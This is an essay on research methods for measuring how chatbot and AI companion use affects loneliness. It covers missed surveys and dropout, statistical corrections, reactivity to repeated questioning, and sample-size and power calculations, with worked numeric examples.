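Despite the name, people may differ a lot in how often they answer, as long as the recorded information accounts for any link between answering and $Y$. For example, people who chat with a companion until 3 a.m. may sleep through the morning survey. If usage logs record their late nights, and people who miss the survey are no lonelier than people who chatted equally late and answered it, a researcher can correct for the missing answers.

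The data are missing not at random if the chance of answering still depends on $Y$ once $X$ is known. For example, someone may ignore a question about loneliness because they feel too lonely to answer it, and the researcher may have recorded nothing else that reveals this. Researchers can't tell which condition holds from the answers they have, because checking would require the missing ones.

An invented example shows how much missed surveys can matter. People rate their loneliness at 6 on bad days and 3 on other days. They answer the survey on 50 percent of bad days and 90 percent of other days. AI use raises the share of bad days from 20 to 30 percent.

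| Per 100 days | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bad days | 20 | 30 |
| Bad days with an answer | 10 | 15 |
| Other days with an answer | 72 | 63 |
| Overall response | 82% | 78% |
| True average loneliness | 3.60 | 3.90 |
| Average of the answers | 3.37 | 3.58 |

The true effect of AI use is 0.30 points, but the observed effect is only 0.21. The surveys missed almost a third of the harm because AI use caused more of the days on which people tend not to answer. This happened even though people in both groups were equally likely to answer on the same kind of day. The problem is hard to detect from the overall response rates, since 82 and 78 percent would both look respectable in a published study.

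The bias would be much worse if people with the chatbot used it on bad days instead of answering the survey. If they answered on 30 percent of bad days, the response rate would be 72 percent and the observed effect would be 0.01.

Missing answers can also exaggerate a harm. People might ignore their phones when out with friends and answer when alone. If they answered on 90 percent of bad days and 50 percent of other days, the observed effect would be 0.38.

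None of these errors would arise if people missed surveys equally often on good and bad days. If someone answers half of the surveys regardless of mood, their answers are still representative of their own life. But they contribute fewer answers than others, so if people who miss more surveys are lonelier, the average of all answers will understate loneliness. Researchers can avoid this by averaging each person's answers first, then averaging across people.

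### How many signals people answer

Participants in experience-sampling studies typically miss about a fifth of the survey prompts they receive. *Ecological momentary assessment: a meta-analysis on designs, samples, and compliance across research fields* (Wrzus and Neubauer, 2023) combined 477 articles covering 677,536 participants and found an average response compliance of 79 percent. Most studies sent six prompts a day for a week, according to a summary in *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*. Compliance was higher when researchers paid participants but was unrelated to the number of prompts. For young people, *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* cites a similar earlier estimate of 78.3 percent, pooled from 36 studies.

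If participants answered 79 percent of the random signals in the four-week protocol for chatbot users, each would answer about 44 of 56. That is plenty for estimating an average, provided the 12 they missed don't fall mainly on bad days.

Other meta-analyses disagree about how a heavier schedule affects compliance. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) covered 488 studies and found lower compliance in those with more days and more measurements in total. *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method* (Vachon, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2019) covered studies of people with major depression, bipolar disorder or psychosis, and found lower compliance with more signals a day. But comparing studies is a poor way to settle the question, because researchers adapt their schedules to their participants. If they pay more for demanding schedules, or send fewer signals to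 people who are likely to struggle, the effect of an extra signal will be hard to see.

Experiments avoid this problem. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to receive a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. For a woman who received three prompts a day, the predicted chance of answering was 89 percent with the short questionnaire and 84 percent with the long one. The number of prompts made no detectable difference. However, students who received nine prompts a day were paid €80 and those who received three were paid €40, so the money may have made up for the extra interruptions.

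Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, kept pay equal across groups. In their first experiment, students answered 71 percent of signals when they got three a day and 68 percent when they got nine. In the second, they answered 75 percent with 33-item surveys and 72 percent with 82-item surveys. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the first experiment could not rule out a drop of up to eight percentage points. Students who got nine signals a day found the study more burdensome than those who got three.

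The two teams may disagree about long questionnaires because they gave people different amounts of time to respond. Eisele and colleagues' students had 90 seconds to start answering, while those in Hasselhorn and colleagues' second experiment had 45 minutes and could finish cooking or talking first. A longer window probably reduces missed surveys, but it also lets people choose when to answer, so their answers may no longer come from random moments in the day.

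Compliance also falls as a study goes on. In Eisele and colleagues' experiment, a woman who received the short questionnaire three times a day had a predicted 91 percent chance of answering on the first day and 84 percent on the last. *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Howard and Lamb, 2023) followed 196 students who drank alcohol and found that compliance fell from 88.9 to 70 percent. Surprise bonuses did not help, and students answered fewer surveys in the week after winning a gift card.

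This decline makes slow harms harder to study, because they should be easiest to see in the final weeks. It can even make a user falsely appear to improve. Suppose 30 percent of a chatbot user's days are bad throughout a study. At first they answer the survey on 90 percent of all days, but by the end they answer on only 50 percent of bad days and still 90 percent of the others. Their average recorded loneliness falls from 3.90 to 3.58, even though their life hasn't changed.

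There is little direct evidence on whether people miss signals because of how they feel. Eisele and colleagues asked students whether they had knowingly ignored a signal since their last answer, and why. The students gave reasons for only 273 of 2,366 missed signals, so most went unexplained. In 70 percent of the explained cases they had been unable to respond, and in 7 percent they had been too stressed. Howard and Lamb found no differences in mental health between students who answered more and those who answered less, but this doesn't show whether the same student skips surveys on bad days.

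Missed signals do at least leave a visible gap, unlike the careless answers that *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes.

### Completion in the AI studies

The main longitudinal studies of AI users report completion in different ways, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Time covered | People counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, month-long trial | 4 weeks | Had at least one conversation and reached the final session | 91.2% |
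| | | Completed every time point | 78.6% |
| Kirk and colleagues, single-session study | About a month | Returned for the follow-up | 86.5% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | AI groups: completed all 12 sessions | 84.3% |
| | | Group without AI: completed both surveys | 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | Fourteen-day group: completed the final survey | 85.9% |
| | | One-day group: completed the final survey | 74.3% |
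| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | Completed the second survey | 37.1% |

Kirk and colleagues had the most complete data. They paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for finished weeks, and allowed one missed session a week. Participants supplied about 94 percent of the possible post-conversation ratings. The researchers found no difference in dropout between the versions of the AI, so dropout is unlikely to explain the differences between warm and cold models.

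Ibrahim and colleagues also report no significant difference in attrition between conditions (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36). These values fit a comparison of three groups, so the test probably covered the three versions of the AI but not the no-AI group. This hardly affects the main comparison between sycophantic and neutral AI, but it would matter more for a comparison with the no-AI group, which had only two surveys to complete and lost fewer people.

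The deactivation experiment has a more serious imbalance. Zhao and colleagues asked the comparison group to give up AI for only one day, partly to prevent unequal dropout, but that group lost about a quarter of its members while the fourteen-day group lost about a seventh, probably because the fourteen-day group had a much larger bonus. The people who stayed for the small bonus may have been more conscientious than those who stayed for the large one, or had more free time, and either difference could be related to loneliness. At the follow-up two weeks later, 76 percent of the fourteen-day group and 66 percent of the one-day group answered. The paper's main text gives no response rate for the daily surveys, which are the evidence that the difference in social contact grew over the two weeks.

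In the Character.AI study, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people do surveys for pay. About 60 percent of the first sample had stopped using Prolific by the time of the second survey, and the researchers had no other way to reach them. Of the roughly 480 people who remained, 439 answered. The loss came mainly from relying on one website to contact participants, and collecting email addresses or phone numbers might have kept far more of them in the study.

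Heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey. Average well-being among respondents would therefore be lower in the second survey even if nobody had changed. Losing heavy users is a particular problem because the study was about the effects of heavy use.

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers rightly kept them in the main analysis and counted their use as zero. The Ash study, by contrast, lost most of the people who stopped using the app early.

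### Why high completion does not mean vulnerable users took part

A completion rate covers only people who signed up. Suppose 2 percent of chatbot users are severely dependent, and they are a quarter as likely as others to join a trial. A trial of 2,000 people would then include about 10 of them instead of 40. If all 10 dropped out, the completion rate would fall by half a percentage point.

Paid survey panels make this more likely, because their members have already shown they can follow instructions and finish tasks on time. In the Character.AI study, the number of tasks a person had previously completed to a researcher's satisfaction was one of the strongest predictors of whether they came back. Kirk and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks before the trial began. This is sensible for data quality, but it could remove people who are exhausted or in distress.

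The trial's sample matched the UK population in age, gender and race, but may not have matched it in loneliness or dependence on AI. About 4 percent of participants, roughly 80 people spread over five versions of the model, had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support before the trial. Even if every participant had completed the trial, that group would have been too small to show much about how such users respond to a warmer chatbot.

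Researchers can get good data from people in serious difficulty. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* covers studies of adolescents and young adults. Compliance ranged from 38 to 92 percent, and many studies had 70 to 80 percent. Researchers often sent repeat reminders or contacted participants personally. Most studies paid participants, often with a bonus for answering a set share of the surveys. Studies of chatbot dependence could also recruit such people through clinics, helplines or the apps themselves. These studies would probably have lower completion than a panel study but be more informative about the people who worry clinicians most.

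### What the statistical corrections assume

Zhao et al. and Ibrahim et al. both used full-information maximum likelihood. This method finds the model that makes all the recorded answers most probable, including those from people who later left. In effect, it uses each person's earlier answers and the pattern among people who stayed to account for missing answers when estimating the averages.

For instance, suppose half of 100 people start with a loneliness score of 4 and the other half with 8. At the end, 45 of the first half answer and average 4, while only 25 of the second half answer and average 7. The 70 final answers average 5.07. The method adjusts for the fact that most of the missing people were lonelier at the start, and gives 5.50.

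That figure is correct if the data are missing at random, meaning here that the 25 lonely people who left would also have averaged 7. If they left because they were getting worse and would have averaged 8.5, the true figure is 5.88. The missing-at-random assumption becomes more plausible when the model includes more of what drives people to leave, such as earlier loneliness, chatbot use and missed surveys.

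Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each person's answer by one divided by their chance of staying. Half of the lonelier people answered at the end, so each of their answers counts twice, while each answer from the others counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times. The weighted average is again 5.50. This method too needs the data to be missing at random. It also needs a correct model of who stays, and everyone must have some chance of staying. If all the most dependent users leave, no answers from similar users remain to be weighted more heavily.

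Kirk et al. and Zhao et al. both used weighting as a check, and their results barely changed, which shows that the results don't depend much on the choice of model. But weighting also assumes that the data were missing at random, so the check is no evidence that they were.

A selection model allows for data that are missing not at random. The Character.AI researchers used the version that the economist James Heckman developed, which has one equation for returning and another for the outcome:

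$$\text{person } i \text{ returns if } \gamma Z_i + v_i > 0 \qquad Y_i = \beta X_i + u_i$$

Here $Z_i$ and $X_i$ are measured characteristics, and $v_i$ and $u_i$ are everything unmeasured that affects returning and the outcome. If the two are correlated, the people who return have unusual outcomes even after adjustment for $X_i$. Their expected outcome is

$$E[Y_i \mid X_i, Z_i, \text{returned}] = \beta X_i + \rho\,\sigma_u\,\frac{\phi(\gamma Z_i)}{\Phi(\gamma Z_i)}$$

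where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of $u_i$, $v_i$ has a standard deviation of 1, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The fraction is large for people who seemed unlikely to return. Including it in the regression removes the bias, if the model is right. In the models of later chatbot use, the estimated correlations were around 0.3. This suggests that people who returned for unmeasured reasons also used chatbots somewhat more than their other answers would predict.

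The model assumes that $u_i$ and $v_i$ follow a joint normal distribution. In practice it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The only candidate in the Character.AI study is the number of tasks participants had completed on Prolific, since the other predictors of returning could easily affect chatbot use or well-being themselves. But someone who has done thousands of online tasks may spend more time alone at a computer, which could be related to both loneliness and chatbot use. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove all bias from unmeasured differences.

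Bounds give a range of possible answers without assuming anything about who left. In the most cautious version, the researcher fills in every missing answer first with the best possible value and then with the worst. In the Character.AI study, 439 of 1,182 people returned. If half of those who returned had become lonelier, the share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful.

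A method by the economist David Lee gives narrower bounds for randomised experiments. In the deactivation experiment, 85.9 percent of the fourteen-day group finished, compared with 74.3 percent of the one-day group. If being in the fourteen-day group never caused anyone to drop out, about 13.5 percent of its finishers are people who would have dropped out of the one-day group. The researcher can't identify these people, so she removes the loneliest 13.5 percent of finishers to get one bound and the least lonely 13.5 percent to get the other. If scores are normally distributed, each removal moves the average by about 0.25 standard deviations. The estimated effect on loneliness was −0.10 standard deviations, so the bounds are about −0.35 and +0.15. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would narrow this range.

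These bounds are pessimistic, since dropout is rarely so closely tied to loneliness. A researcher can instead ask how different the people who left would have to be to overturn the result. About 14 percent of the fourteen-day group didn't finish. If they ended up 0.7 standard deviations lonelier than the finishers in their group, and those who left the one-day group were as lonely as those who finished, the true effect would be zero. A difference of 0.7 is large but possible if some people left because they missed a chatbot that comforted them.

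Usage logs can provide information that no correction can recover from survey answers alone, as long as logging continues after people stop answering. The logs can show whether someone who left the study also gave up the chatbot or started using it for four hours a night. They can also show whether people chat more than usual around the times when they miss a survey. Researchers have to get consent at the start and collect the logs automatically. Zhao and colleagues asked people to share their ChatGPT records in the follow-up survey, so they had no later usage records for anyone who didn't answer it.

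Researchers can use logs to correct for missing answers about loneliness only if they can tell from the logs which days were bad. In the bad-days example, suppose people with the chatbot have unusually long chats on 80 percent of bad days and 10 percent of other days. Weighting their answers to account for how often people respond after long and short chats would raise average loneliness from 3.58 to 3.71. The true value is 3.90, so even with logs this informative, the correction would remove less than half of the error.

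If one group in a trial has no chatbot, it has no chatbot logs, so researchers can use logs to correct only the group with AI. Even if the logs identified bad days perfectly, this would give an estimated effect of 3.90 − 3.37 = 0.53, which is further from the true 0.30 than the uncorrected 0.21. Using records that exist for both groups, such as phone calls, messages and total screen time, would avoid this.

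## When being studied changes the user

Even people who answer every survey can give misleading data, because taking part in a study may change how they behave, feel or answer, an effect researchers call reactivity. Suppose a woman who uses a companion chatbot joins a study that asks every evening how lonely she is. The question may make her notice that she has been alone all day, so she calls her sister or opens the chatbot. After a week, she may rate her loneliness lower although she feels no different. She may stop telling the chatbot about her divorce because researchers can read the conversations. If she guesses that they expect AI to make people lonely, she may report more loneliness to please them. The changes in her phone calls and chatbot use would be real, but these changes in her ratings would not reflect how lonely she feels.

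### First answers that are too high

For more than 50 years, researchers have noticed that people report fewer and milder symptoms the second time they take a survey. People may overstate their symptoms at first, understate them later, or improve because they answered the questions. *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (Shrout, Stadler and colleagues, 2018) investigated this by randomly assigning people to start answering on different dates.

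Their first experiment followed law graduates around the time of their bar exam. Most kept a diary from five weeks before the exam until a week after it, while smaller groups started later. A week after the exam, the diary keepers had calmed down. Graduates who answered for the first time that day reported 0.84 standard deviations more morning anxiety than the diary keepers, although their exam was over too. This suggests that first answers are too high. But only 23 graduates started that day, and another group that started the day before the exam reported no more anxiety than the diary keepers.

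In another of the four experiments, 246 students preparing for science exams started the study on one of seven days. Their first morning rating of anxiety was too high by 0.56 standard deviations, but their first evening rating was not. When the researchers surveyed students only every two months, the bias was between 0.15 and 0.29 standard deviations. It was generally larger for anxiety and physical symptoms than for good moods or behaviour.

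In *Bias in Self-Reports*, Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) found the bias again in larger online experiments. Among 1,856 people who answered on the same day, newcomers reported anxiety 0.33 standard deviations higher than people who had also answered the day before. Ratings of feeling lively and cheerful hardly differed. With two weeks between surveys, newcomers scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher on symptoms of anxiety, depression and physical illness.

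Experience-sampling studies have found less of this bias. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (Cerino, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared first and later answers in seven such studies and found combined differences between −0.05 and 0.14 standard deviations. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no bias with either numbered scales or sliders. Anvari and colleagues object that the seven studies did not randomise start dates, so real changes in mood could have hidden the bias. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence for this to have happened in most of them.

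It is also unclear whether the bias depends on the survey being new or the question being new. Arslan, Reitz and colleagues (2021), in *Routinely randomize potential sources*, found no sign of the bias in the diaries of more than 1,200 women, and suggested that it may affect a person's first survey but not their first encounter with each question. But in one of Anvari and colleagues' experiments, half the participants took a survey without anxiety questions, and the next day all of them answered the anxiety questions for the first time. If only the first survey mattered, the people who had not taken the earlier survey should have reported more anxiety than the others, but they did not. Until this is settled, it is safest to let participants practise on the actual questions.

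### How the bias could pass for a benefit

In Anvari and colleagues' two-week experiment, newcomers averaged 9.17 on a standard depression questionnaire, and people who had answered it before averaged 8.47. If a company surveyed new users of a companion app at download and again two weeks later, their average score could fall by 0.7 points even if the app did nothing. If the app raised depression by 0.4 points, the average would still fall by 0.3, and the company could advertise a benefit.

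The bias is about as large as the effects researchers are looking for. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation. Their two groups answered the same surveys, so the bias can't explain that result, but it could easily produce a change of this size in a study without a comparison group. It might also have contributed to De Freitas and colleagues' finding that loneliness fell most on the first day of using a companion. Neither Shrout and colleagues nor Anvari and colleagues report results for loneliness, so the idea that the bias affects it is a guess based on their results for similar feelings.

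The bias is a poor explanation for the improvements among users of the mental health chatbot Ash. That study mostly asked about good things, such as life satisfaction and sleep quality, so if people's first answers were too high, their scores should have fallen.

Surveying people more often reduces the error caused by an inflated first answer. Suppose someone's loneliness never changes, but their first answer is 0.33 standard deviations too high. With one survey at the start and one at the end, their loneliness appears to fall by 0.33. A straight line fitted to four weekly answers falls by 0.30, while one fitted to 28 daily answers falls by only 0.07. Shrout and colleagues suggest discarding the first answers or giving people experience with the questions beforehand. In a trial that introduces a chatbot, researchers should collect these early answers before people get the chatbot. Otherwise,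 discarding them would also discard evidence of the chatbot's first effects.

### Questions that change feelings and habits

Eisele, Vachon and colleagues also looked for slower changes in their compliance experiment, which sent students three, six or nine signals a day (*A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*). Over the two weeks, the 151 students in the analysis reported less and less positive mood, while negative mood and rumination showed no trend. They also rated themselves as less aware of their emotions, although in interviews students said they had become more aware. They rarely reported changing their routine because they expected a signal. The number of signals had no detectable effect on these trends in mood or awareness. If the questions were lowering students' mood, nine signals a day should probably have lowered it more than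 three, though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, prompted 313 students to answer questions either three or nine times a day for a week. Students became more certain of what they were feeling, but their mood did not change systematically. The increase was similar in both groups, but this comparison is a weak test of whether frequent questions cause it, because both groups answered the questions about certainty only three times a day.

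Most of the earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues review found no reactivity in pain, stress or drinking. A few found increases, including in suicidality among teenagers and in misuse of prescription drugs. Ottenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people with few symptoms of depression became happier with frequent questioning, while people with more symptoms became happier with less frequent questioning. An average effect close to zero could therefore hide harm to the depressed or lonely users whom chatbot researchers most want to study.

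Repetition can also make answers more uniform. In a study by Eisele and colleagues, students varied their ratings less as the study went on, either because they had learned to use the scale consistently or because they were bored. The link between pleasant events and good mood also weakened, which suggests boredom. However, Hasselhorn and colleagues found that students who got nine signals a day varied their mood ratings as much as students who got three.

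If chatbot conversations seem to lift people's mood less in the fourth week of a study than in the first, the chatbot may have lost its appeal, or participants may have grown bored with the mood questions and started tapping the same number every time. Researchers can check whether other links, such as the one between mood and being with friends, have weakened too, which would suggest boredom with the questions.

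There is little direct evidence on whether a question about loneliness makes someone call a friend or open a chatbot. In *Your screen time app is keeping track*, a field study of 242 people, Zimmermann found that tracking screen time made people more aware of their phone use but was less likely to reduce it. A loneliness question may have a stronger effect because it arrives on the same phone as the chatbot and draws attention to a need the chatbot seems to meet.

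Researchers could test this by sending signals at random times and using usage logs to compare the half hour after each signal with the same half hour on days when no signal arrived. If people opened the chatbot in 12 percent of half hours after a signal and 8 percent of the others, the signals would have prompted a third of the chats that followed them. Over the 56 random signals in the four-week protocol, that would be about two extra chats per person.

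### Logged conversations and compulsory sessions

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently from people who use it for their own purposes. In a study of smartphone use, 25 people installed a tracking app that could also read a record of their earlier phone use. During the first week of tracking, their app sessions were shorter than before, but they used apps just as often. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that tracking changes how people use their phones.

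Recording chatbot transcripts could affect people more than recording their minutes of use, because transcripts reveal far more. Someone might chat for as long as usual but not mention an affair or a suicidal thought. A study would then underestimate how much people confide in chatbots, and it could miss the model's worst replies because nobody raised the subjects that lead to them. Recording only times and message lengths should reduce the problem. Safeguards can also remind people that they are being watched. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button in every conversation for reporting harm, which was a sensible precaution but not a normal part of chatbot use.

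Compulsory sessions depart further from ordinary life. Kirk and colleagues required a conversation every weekday, but only a third of their participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and few had done so every week. In ordinary use, someone who got bored would stop, and someone who became dependent might chat until 3 a.m. and skip work the next day. The trial kept bored people talking and limited everyone's conversations with the study's AI to a few minutes a day.

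Requiring participants to use a chatbot on a fixed schedule removes much of what researchers want to measure if the harm lies partly in choosing the chatbot over sleep or friends. It may also exaggerate harm by making people talk about their problems on days when they would rather not. One compromise is to require a few conversations at the start, then leave the chatbot available without paying participants to use it, and record who comes back.

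### Guessing what the researchers expect

Participants may also give the answers they think researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. *FITNET's Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Is Ineffective and May Impede Natural Recovery*, a critical review of an online treatment for chronic fatigue, reports that an analysis of more than 1,300 clinical trials found more bias in subjective outcomes than in objective ones when people knew which treatment they were getting.

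The risk that participants' expectations will shift their answers depends on what a study compares. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to only one version of the AI and would have struggled to guess that others had a colder one. The risk is greater in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where participants knew they had given up AI, although the comparison group's one-day break may have made expectations more similar. Researchers could measure the problem by randomly telling some participants that AI may relieve loneliness and others that it may deepen it, both of which are true. Any difference between the two groups' answers would show how far expectations could shift them.

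Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating, especially if it requires some sacrifice. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants who chose to stay and say goodbye to their AI had rated their sadness about the conversations ending at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 among those who left at once. The sadness ratings therefore seem to reflect more than a wish to please. But a courteous person might both report sadness and say goodbye, so politeness could still explain some of the difference.

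### Sadness in the final week

These ratings of sadness, the trial's measure of separation distress, rose mostly in the final week. Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays this referred to a weekend off, but on the fourth it referred to losing the AI for good.

The average rise of 1.92 points a week therefore doesn't show that sadness rose steadily. If sadness had stayed flat for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points on the last Friday, a straight line through the four averages would have the same slope. The same jump would give many individuals a rising trend, so it has probably inflated the share of participants who appeared to want the AI more while liking it less.

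There is still a good case that the rise reflects attachment. People often don't realise how attached they are until they are about to lose something, so we would expect the strongest reaction at the end. Sadness also rose about 0.9 points a week faster with warmer models than with colder ones, even though every group had the same schedule. However, this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the schedule could still have produced it, since the end of the study would matter more to people with a more likeable AI.

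Some of the sadness may have had little to do with the AI. The trial gave participants a paid daily routine, and 93 percent said they had enjoyed it. Every week, the researchers also had participants discuss whether they were willing to continue with the study, which may have drawn attention to its end.

The rise in sadness in the final week is reasonable evidence that some people were attached to the AI, but weak evidence that their attachment grew over the month. They might have been just as sad if the trial had ended after a week. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to lose access after one, two or four weeks and compare how sad they are on their last day of access. If attachment grows with exposure, the four-week group should be the saddest. Researchers could also let another group keep access beyond the fourth week to see whether sadness rises even when no ending is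 near.

### What a comparison group cancels

If reactivity changes the average answer by $R_{\text{chatbot}}$ in the group with a chatbot and by $R_{\text{comparison}}$ in the group without one, a randomised trial measures

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{effect} + (R_{\text{chatbot}} - R_{\text{comparison}})$$

Initial elevation usually cancels, because people with and without a chatbot are equally new to the questions. Reactions that depend on having a chatbot do not cancel. In an invented example, a chatbot has no effect on loneliness by itself, and everyone would score 50 without the questions. A daily question about loneliness prompts people without the chatbot to call a friend, which lowers their score to 46. People with the chatbot open it instead and stay at 50, which leaves a 4-point gap between the groups. Half of each group, chosen at random, answers only at the end. Initial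 elevation makes their answers 2 points too high, so they score 52 with or without the chatbot.

| Average loneliness | Asked every day | Asked only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46 | 52 |
| Chatbot | 50 | 52 |

The chatbot seems to raise loneliness by 4 points among people who answer questions every day, but it makes no difference among people who answer only at the end, for whom the initial 2-point elevation cancels out. The 4-point difference is real for people who answer daily, but it is weak evidence about ordinary users, whom nobody questions.

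Groups can also react differently because researchers ask them different things. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal topics rated their mood before and after each conversation, while people who discussed politics rated their views on the policy. The personal-topics group therefore had about 40 extra occasions to examine their feelings. This might have contributed to their slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, or to their growing reliance on the AI. The extra ratings can't explain the differences between warm and cold models, because the researchers randomised topic and warmth separately.

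### Measuring reactivity

Including a group that answers questions only at the end of the study can reveal the total effect of repeated questioning, but leaves no record of that group's earlier weeks. Randomly assigning people to be questioned many times or only a few times keeps a record for both groups and shows whether more questioning produces more change. This design can't detect a reaction that even a few rounds of questions set off, because both groups would have it.

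Staggered starts are best for detecting initial elevation. Researchers recruit everyone at once, randomly assign start dates, and compare newcomers with experienced participants on the same day, so exams, holidays and news affect both groups equally. If everyone has already started together, researchers can compare the first day with the same weekday a week later, but this is less reliable because people's lives may have changed during the week. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* (Blozis, 2024) makes this comparison using daily telephone interviews of US adults. Arslan and colleagues recommend routinely randomising which questions people see, in what order, when and how often, so that every study provides some evidence about its own reactivity.

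Existing chatbot users' old logs can show whether joining a study changed their behaviour. A ChatGPT export includes conversations from before the person heard of the study. If someone chatted for 40 minutes a day in the month before enrolling and 25 minutes a day afterwards, the study may have made them cut down. But people may also join when their use is unusually high, in which case it would have fallen anyway. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning some volunteers to wait a month before the surveys start, and collecting their logs from that month too. The waiting group would show how much use falls without surveys, although its members would know that a study of their chatbot use was coming.

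## How many people, how many signals and how much money

Each group that researchers add to check for reactivity leaves fewer people in the other groups, so the study has to be larger. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. They can raise power by recruiting more people or by surveying each person more often, but one usually helps more than the other.

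### People against signals

When researchers estimate the average within-person effect of chatbot use on, say, loneliness, the variance of their estimate is approximately

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{T^2}{N} + \frac{S^2}{N \times K \times V}$$

- $T^2$ is the variance of the true effects across people (the variance of the random slopes).
- $S^2$ is the residual variance, meaning the ups and downs in loneliness that use doesn't explain.
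- $N$ is the number of people and $K$ is the number of answers from each.
- $V$ is the variance of each person's use around their own average.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. A study has 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. For example, suppose $T^2$ is 0.04 and $S^2$ and $V$ are both 1.

| People | Answers each | Total answers | Standard error | Smallest effect with 80% power |
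|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 80 | 16,000 | 0.016 | 0.045 |
| 400 | 40 | 16,000 | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 0.015 | 0.042 |

Doubling the number of people improves precision much more than doubling the number of answers per person. A study of 400 people with 20 answers each gives a more precise estimate than one of 200 people with 80 each, with half as many answers in total. More answers per person reduce only the second term of the formula. With 200 people, the standard error can't fall below 0.014 however often they answer, because another 200 people might have reacted differently to chatbots.

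More answers per person help if researchers want to know how each person reacts. With 20 answers, the standard error of one person's effect is 0.22, and more than half of the variation between the individual estimates is noise. With 40 answers, the standard error falls to 0.16, which is still nearly as large as the 0.20 spread of true effects between people.

Cost matters too. For a fixed budget, the formula implies that the best number of answers per person is

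$$K = \sqrt{\frac{S^2}{T^2 \times V} \times \frac{\text{cost per person}}{\text{cost per answer}}}$$

If recruiting someone costs £20 and each answer costs 50p, the best number in this example is about 32. *Finding the Optimal Number of Persons (N) and Time Points (T)* (2023) offers an app that does a similar search for models with lagged effects.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that everyone gives the same number of answers and varies their use by the same amount. $K$ counts answers received, so at the typical compliance of 79 percent, getting 40 answers requires sending about 51 signals. Someone who chats for exactly 20 minutes every day contributes nothing, since they have no heavier or lighter days to compare. If the variance of use were 0.25 instead of 1, the standard error in the first row of the table would rise from 0.018 to 0.026.

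The formula also treats the errors in successive answers as independent, but a bad mood at noon often lasts until 3 p.m. If both the errors and chatbot use correlate at 0.43 from one answer to the next, the second term grows by about 45 percent and the standard error rises to about 0.020. A larger study does not remove bias from shared causes, such as bad days.

*Selection of the Number of Participants in Intensive Longitudinal Studies* (Lafit, Adolf and colleagues, 2021) provides a free app that uses simulation to account for correlated errors. The researcher enters the expected effect, how much it varies between people, and the other variances. The app then generates, for example, 1,000 artificial data sets, analyses each one and counts how often the effect is significant.

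In one example, people with depression each report their negative mood and loss of pleasure 70 times. With only 15 people, the simulated power to detect the average association between the two is 96 percent, and the simple formula gives the same figure. The next example compares how strongly negative mood carries over in people with depression (0.30) and in healthy people (0.20). The power to detect this difference is 34 percent with 20 people per group, and passes 80 percent only with about 80 per group. A study large enough to find an average effect may therefore be far too small to show that lonely users react differently from others.

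The app assumes equally spaced signals and no missing answers. The accuracy of its results also depends on the values entered, which often come from a small pilot study. Lafit and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with a range of plausible values.

### When more surveys help more than more people

Recruiting more people isn't an advantage in every design. *Analytical Wald Power for Lagged Coefficients* (Cao, 2026) considers a researcher who can afford 1,200 completed surveys and plans to use the random-intercept cross-lagged model. For a lagged effect of 0.08, surveying 400 people three times gives 23 percent power, while surveying 300 people four times gives 36 percent. The fourth survey probably helps so much because three are barely enough to separate people's lasting differences from their temporary ones. In Cao's simulations with 200 people, the software also failed to produce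 usable estimates in about 8 percent of three-survey studies but only 1 percent of four-survey studies.

Neither design comes close to 80 percent power. Even a study that surveyed 400 people four times would detect an effect of 0.08 only 45 percent of the time, although it would detect one of 0.16 about 97 percent of the time. Cao also cites work by Revol and colleagues showing that the best design for an experience-sampling study on a fixed budget depends on how researchers pay participants.

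The length of the study also matters for slow harms. *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (2022) shows that power rises with longer follow-up and as the share of people exposed approaches half. Suppose a researcher estimates how fast each person's loneliness is rising from 28 answers given over four weeks. Spreading those answers over eight weeks would halve the error in each person's trend, while doubling the number of answers within the four weeks would reduce it by only 29 percent.

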